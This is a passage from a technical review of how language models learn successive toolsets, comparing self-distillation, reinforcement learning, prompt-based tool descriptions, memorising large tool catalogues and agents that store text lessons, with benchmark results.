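The same argument applies to SDFT, whose teacher has also seen one particular answer, so the argument can't explain why SDFT kept its skills and SDPO did not. A high learning rate alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with SDFT, all at least half of SDPO's. They also used a moving teacher, which was disastrous for SDPO in the four-skill sequence.

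The source of the teacher's information is a more promising explanation. SDFT's teacher gets a fixed example from the dataset for every request. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the teacher got a solution the model had written earlier, so flaws in the model's own outputs could become training targets. The models and tasks also differed, and nobody ran SDFT in the four-skill sequence. The results show that on-policy training alone doesn't guarantee retention, but not that SDFT would have failed.

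### A theory that leaves out the hardest case

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, explain mathematically why self-distillation could cause less forgetting. They treat reasoning as a route through a network of points. Most steps are routine, but a few are essential, and the teacher gets a hint about those. In their model, self-distillation changes the student's behaviour only at the points the hint covers. Supervised fine-tuning changes it at every point along the example's route, so it can overwrite routine steps that an older task still needs.

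They prove that self-distillation keeps the old task under these conditions, while supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of conflicting old routes towards zero. The drawback is that self-distillation leaves some of the original model's routine mistakes uncorrected. In a small experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned algebra and then probability. It kept its algebra with self-distillation but lost much of it with supervised fine-tuning. However, the researchers also limited how far the teacher's hints could shift the probabilities, so this self-distillation changed the model less than it otherwise would have.

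The proof assumes that related tasks never need different essential steps at the same point. Successive toolsets can easily violate this assumption. With the two weather tools, the essential step is choosing between them, so a hint about the new tool would change the decision that the old toolset depends on.

### When the model has to recall the tools

None of these five papers trains a model on one toolset and then another. ToolAlpaca's prompts describe the tools, which makes the task easier than if the model had to recall them from its weights.

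Reinforcement learning may not even get started on such a tool. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the correct call. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

In more than 99% of cases, every attempt gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from GRPO. Training only on correct answers takes less compute but has the same problem, because there are almost no correct answers to keep. Developers would have to put the descriptions in the prompt at first, or begin with supervised fine-tuning and accept the forgetting it may cause.

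SDFT can avoid this problem because its teacher has seen the correct call and can raise the probability of a name the student would never have written. A test by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that this works. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Before this, the model answered no questions fully correctly. It answered 89% fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. Tool names and arguments are also facts to memorise, but the test didn't measure whether the model later forgot what it had learned.

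A model may also forget more when the new calls are very unfamiliar. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning preserved old behaviour when the new target was fairly close to something the model already did. As they moved the target further away, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning too.

The experiment by Qiu and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to the real problem because the model had to recall its tools. Its score on the previous family still fell to zero under a standard form of reinforcement learning. For toolsets that a model must recall, this result matters more than GRPO's success on ToolAlpaca, so on-policy training is a poor substitute for replay.

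## Can the tools stay in the prompt instead of the weights?

Tools can stay in the prompt if the model is capable and has a modest number of well-described tools. Developers can then add a tool by putting its description in the prompt, without changing any weights. This works less well for small models, for catalogues of thousands of tools, and for tools whose descriptions leave out the rules for using them. The studies below cover one large toolset learned in two stages, tool use as one skill among several, and agents whose weights never change. None of them trained a model's weights on one toolset after another.

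### The objection to training on tools at all

Developers may not have to train the model on each new toolset, as the remedies so far assume. If the application sends each tool's description with the request, adding a tool only means adding a paragraph of text. When a supplier renames an argument, someone edits one line, whereas a trained model needs new examples and perhaps another round of replay. The total collapses reported earlier all happened without tool descriptions in the prompt. SDPO also damaged the use of tools that were described in the prompt, but only through further training, which this approach avoids.

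Adding `fetch_forecast` to a prompt that already describes `get_weather` can still make it harder for the model to choose between them, but the developer can fix that by rewording or removing a description.

### Long prompts and large catalogues

If each tool description takes 200 tokens, fifty tools take 10,000 tokens, which is practical for many applications. A catalogue of 47,000 tools would take 9.4 million tokens for every request, so the application has to search for relevant descriptions first, and the search can miss the right tool.

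*ToolSense* tested two kinds of search on a catalogue of that size, using short requests such as "Create a branded short link for our product page". Embedding search returned a correct tool in its top 50 results for 55.6% of the requests, and keyword search did so for 32.4%.

Company catalogues can be even harder to search because they contain many near-duplicates. *TRACE* (Sistla, Hathidara and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the 2023 benchmark of the same name) studied an AI assistant for business software at SAP. In a sample of 609 sessions, about 82% of the failures involved more than ten tools with overlapping descriptions. To choose between them, the assistant needed rules that weren't in the descriptions, such as which API handles records from before 2024.

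Giving a model the documents it needs doesn't guarantee that it will act correctly. In the banking part of τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, an agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that the best published models solve about 25% of the tasks in one attempt, and only about 40% when the prompt contains the documents they need.

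Training can sometimes do better than reading. ParaTool's separate adapters, for example, scored a few points higher than documentation and examples in the prompt.

### Training the model to look tools up

Developers can also train a model to find and read tool descriptions in general, while leaving the descriptions outside the weights. In Gorilla, an early example from 2023, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with retrieved documentation in its prompts so that it would learn to use whatever documentation appeared there. Hammer's function masking, described earlier, has a similar aim.

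*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 28 servers, each with a group of tools. The agent starts with a short index of the servers. It opens one, sees only the names of its tools, and loads the full descriptions of those it selects.

Without training, loading tool descriptions on demand made agents worse. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, scored 4.38 out of 10 for completing tasks when its prompt contained every description. When it loaded them as needed, it used 23% fewer tokens but scored 3.62. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 2.36 with on-demand loading. Letting it write Python programs to make its tool calls raised the score to 2.94.

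Gupta and colleagues then trained the small model on 304 tasks by reinforcement learning. GPT-5 wrote a scoring checklist for each task in advance, and a 30B model used it to grade every attempt. With this training and the Python programs, Qwen3-4B reached 4.15, close to Kimi's best score. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers ever combined the checklists with the programs, but the score without checklists was still 3.91.

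These scores come from new tasks on the same 28 servers, so some of the gain may be due to familiarity with those servers. But a model that has learned to look up tools can also use that skill with the next toolset, whereas memorised names and arguments only help with the old one.

### 47,000 tools in the weights

At the other extreme, a model can memorise the entire catalogue. *ToolSense* used 46,980 tools from a public API marketplace and gave each one its own new token, as *ToolkenGPT* did for far fewer tools. Training had two stages:

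1. **Memorising:** the model read a tool's description and learned to produce its token. Some versions also practised describing a tool from its token and picking the right token from five similar ones.
2. **Retrieving:** the model learned from about 195,000 examples to answer a user's request with the right token.

After each stage, the researchers gave the model a tool's token without its description and asked about the tool. They used 496 multiple-choice questions with four options in one test and 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tool accepts images, in another. The table shows accuracy after memorising, then after retrieval training.

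| Model and version | Multiple choice (chance: 25%) | Yes or no (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, one memorising exercise | 55.4% → 31.4% | 57.8% → 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, three exercises, LoRA | 44.8% → 41.7% | 79.8% → 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, three exercises | 74.0% → 72.8% | 53.6% → 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one exercise, LoRA | 64.9% → 49.0% | 51.4% → 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, three exercises, LoRA | 75.0% → 76.4% | 62.4% → 65.6% |

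Sistla and colleagues, two of whom led the *ToolSense* study, cite it as showing that retrieval training destroys tool knowledge. That is true of the first row but too strong as a general claim. In five of the seven runs with Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 12B, multiple-choice accuracy either rose or fell by less than two points. LoRA did not reliably protect tool knowledge. When trained with one memorising exercise, Qwen lost 15.9 points with LoRA but only 1.4 with full fine-tuning.

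Qwen's results also differed between the two tests. It answered nearly three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly but did little better than chance on the yes-or-no questions. It may have eliminated implausible options without much knowledge of the tool.

Retrieval depended heavily on how users phrased their requests. On long, detailed requests like those in training, the original version of Gemma 3 4B included a correct tool among its top 50 answers 95.7% of the time. On the short requests, the rate was 43.8%, lower than that of the embedding search.

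Training the model on short requests instead raised its score on short requests to 87.8% and lowered its score on detailed requests to 86.6%. A model can therefore beat a search engine if it is trained on the right kind of request. However, the same generator wrote the short requests for both training and testing, which gave the trained model an advantage. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions also fell further, to 26.0%.

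### Preserving the knowledge with reasoning

TRACE tries to prevent this loss by having the model reason before it names a tool. A larger model writes the reasoning for each training example, comparing the plausible tools and explaining which one fits. The researchers then replace each tool's name in the reasoning with its token, so the model keeps seeing the token alongside facts about the tool. Some examples also apply one of 123 business rules written by experts. For example, one rule directs the model to answer "Show my cost center details" with the employee information tool instead of a similar one for work assignments.

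Sistla and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B on 8,283 private SAP tools for human resources (HR) and finance. They tested it on questions about the tools and on 454 exam questions about business practice:

| Training so far | HR tools | Finance tools | Business practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising only | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69.2% |
| Then ordinary retrieval training | 24.3% | 23.5% | 33.7% |
| Or retrieval training with reasoning | 57.7% | 67.8% | 61.5% |
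| Or the same with business rules | 56.7% | 71.0% | 56.4% |

Ordinary retrieval training reduced every score to near chance. Some of that loss may be in the ability to answer questions at all, because accuracy also collapsed on the business questions, which were not about tools. On yes-or-no questions, the model scored exactly 50.0% for both groups of tools, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer on a balanced test. The model may still have known the facts, as in the experiment with invented biographies.

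It is also unclear whether TRACE preserves what the model memorised. A version that skipped the memorising stage and went straight to retrieval training with reasoning did better on the tool questions than one that had memorised the catalogue first (74.0% against 68.7% for HR, and 81.8% against 70.0% for finance). The reasoning examples may have taught the model the facts, or it may have been able to guess many of the answers.

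The comparison with search matters more to a developer. On real requests from the company's assistant, TRACE with business rules listed the correct tool 85.5% of the time for HR and 60.2% for finance. An embedding search that passed 50 candidates and any relevant rules to Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% for HR and 56.1% for finance. The difference was 25 requests for HR but only five for finance.

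This doesn't prove that the weights are a better place for the rules. Claude could choose only from the 50 candidates, so it would fail whenever the search missed the right tool. TRACE also listed two or three tools per request on average, which makes it easier to include the correct one. TRACE was about ten times as fast as an older method of retrieving tools from the weights, but the researchers don't compare its speed with the search system's.

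Both SAP studies used a fixed catalogue. Neither tested what happens to the old tools when the model has to learn new ones.

### Agents that write down what they learn

An agent can also learn from experience without training, by saving lessons as text and reading them later. Tablan and colleagues tested this on 97 of the banking tasks. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for in later conversations. It attempted every task four times. In one version it saw only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also saw the correct actions after each failure.

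Averaged over the four attempts, Mistral Large succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory, 10.3% with success-or-failure feedback and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

Most of the benefit came from repeating the same tasks. By the time the agent first tried the later tasks, its memory held lessons from many earlier ones. Yet on first attempts, Mistral solved only nine tasks with corrections, compared with six without memory. Claude solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory.

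*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) found that lessons can also help with different tasks. GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 requests, searching for tools among hundreds of candidates. After every 20 requests, it updated two lists of up to ten lessons each, one from what had worked and one from what had gone wrong. Using these lessons raised the share of correct final answers from 68.1% to 73.2%.

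Many of the lessons were about how to search. One request was for a fact about the number 42, links to diversity resources, and an example of the word "excellent" in use. Without memory, the agent ran one broad search, found only a dictionary tool, and made up the links. With memory, it searched for each part separately and found tools for all three.

Such advice isn't tied to particular tools, so it can carry over to new ones. In a test with two users whose requests had little in common, accuracy was 72.0% without memory, 75.0% with a fixed list of the other user's lessons, and 78.5% when the agent kept updating that list.

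### Forgetting can return in the text

Saved lessons can still interfere with each other. A new rule may push an older one off a limited list, or the agent may apply the new rule to a similar request that needs a different action. The evidence for tools so far is mostly reassuring. Of the 13 banking tasks that Mistral solved at least once without memory, it still solved 11 with success-or-failure feedback and 10 with corrections. Tablan and colleagues say chance alone could explain losses this small.

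*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* kept the mix of subjects constant throughout each sequence, so it didn't test whether new lessons crowd out old ones. It cites evidence that a poor memory method can lead to worse results than having no memory. On 50 trading tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54% of the time without memory but only 14% with a method called ACE. The paper's own method reached 80.7%.

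*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of forgetting in text. The researchers adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, then financial questions, then biology. One method, GEPA, left the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrote a single prompt. Their own method, EFRE, keeps several prompts and chooses one for each request. It accepts a revision only if performance improves on the new task and stays at 90% or more of its previous level on up to 20 stored old examples. If a revision fails the second test, EFRE tries to adapt another prompt or creates a new one.

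The table compares these with methods that train the weights. Each pair of scores shows accuracy just after learning a task, then after biology.

| Method | Tool use | Finance | Final average, with biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one rewritten prompt | 56.3% → 57.3% | 53.2% → 28.1% | 40.6% |
| EFRE, prompts revised by Qwen3-8B | 60.3% → 61.2% | 65.8% → 63.8% | 58.8% |
| EFRE, prompts revised by GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.8% → 66.2% | 69.8% → 68.3% | 63.1% |
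| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.3% → 57.8% | 29.2% → 10.3% | 34.9% |
| GRPO | 68.1% → 51.2% | 65.8% → 65.7% | 55.6% |
| SDFT | 63.8% → 62.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 58.1% |
| SDPO | 64.8% → 64.7% | 62.8% → 58.3% | 58.7% |

With GEPA, the finance score fell by 25 points even though no weights changed. Tool use held up, but GEPA had improved it by only about one point, so there was little gain to lose. GPT-5.6 Luna is a more informative case because GEPA raised its tool-use score more, from 66.2% to 71.3%. That score was still 69.8% at the end, while finance fell from 68.3% to 46.2%. The tool prompts already contained information about the relevant tools, and rewriting the general instructions could not erase it.

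EFRE largely avoided the loss in finance, but its check on old examples can't be the whole reason. With the check effectively switched off, so that every useful revision passes and EFRE never needs a second prompt, average performance on the older tasks fell by only 2.6 points during biology, compared with 11.8 for GEPA. EFRE also needs stored examples, as replay does, and a way to choose the right prompt, much as separate adapters need a way to choose the right adapter.

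EFRE clearly outperformed SDFT and SDPO only when a stronger model revised the prompts. When Qwen3-8B revised its own prompts, the three methods did about equally well. In the same table, GRPO lost 17 points on tool use and SDPO lost almost none, the reverse of their order in the four-skill sequence. The models, tasks and settings differed between the two comparisons, so neither method reliably forgets less.

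### Who should still fine-tune on toolsets?

Fine-tuning makes the most sense for developers who need a small model, perhaps because it must run cheaply or on their own computers. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest training such a model to find and read tool descriptions before training it to memorise them.

A company with thousands of overlapping tools may also benefit, especially if experts can write down the rules for choosing between them. TRACE's advantage on HR requests depended on those rules. Without them, it listed the correct tool only 53.4% of the time, less often than the search system. Before training, a company should check whether better search or more candidates would solve the problem, because it can update a search index without retraining the model.

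For a single toolset that rarely changes, training can be worthwhile even if it causes forgetting later. GRPO had the highest tool-use score of any method Liu and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B, as long as no other training followed. But the full three-task sequence took 75.6 GPU-hours with GRPO, compared with 6.8 with EFRE when Qwen3-8B revised its own prompts.

If new toolsets keep arriving and the model already uses tool descriptions well, these studies give little reason to train each toolset into the weights. TInR's two-step design leaves the model less to memorise, but the developer still has to train the model whenever a new tool arrives.
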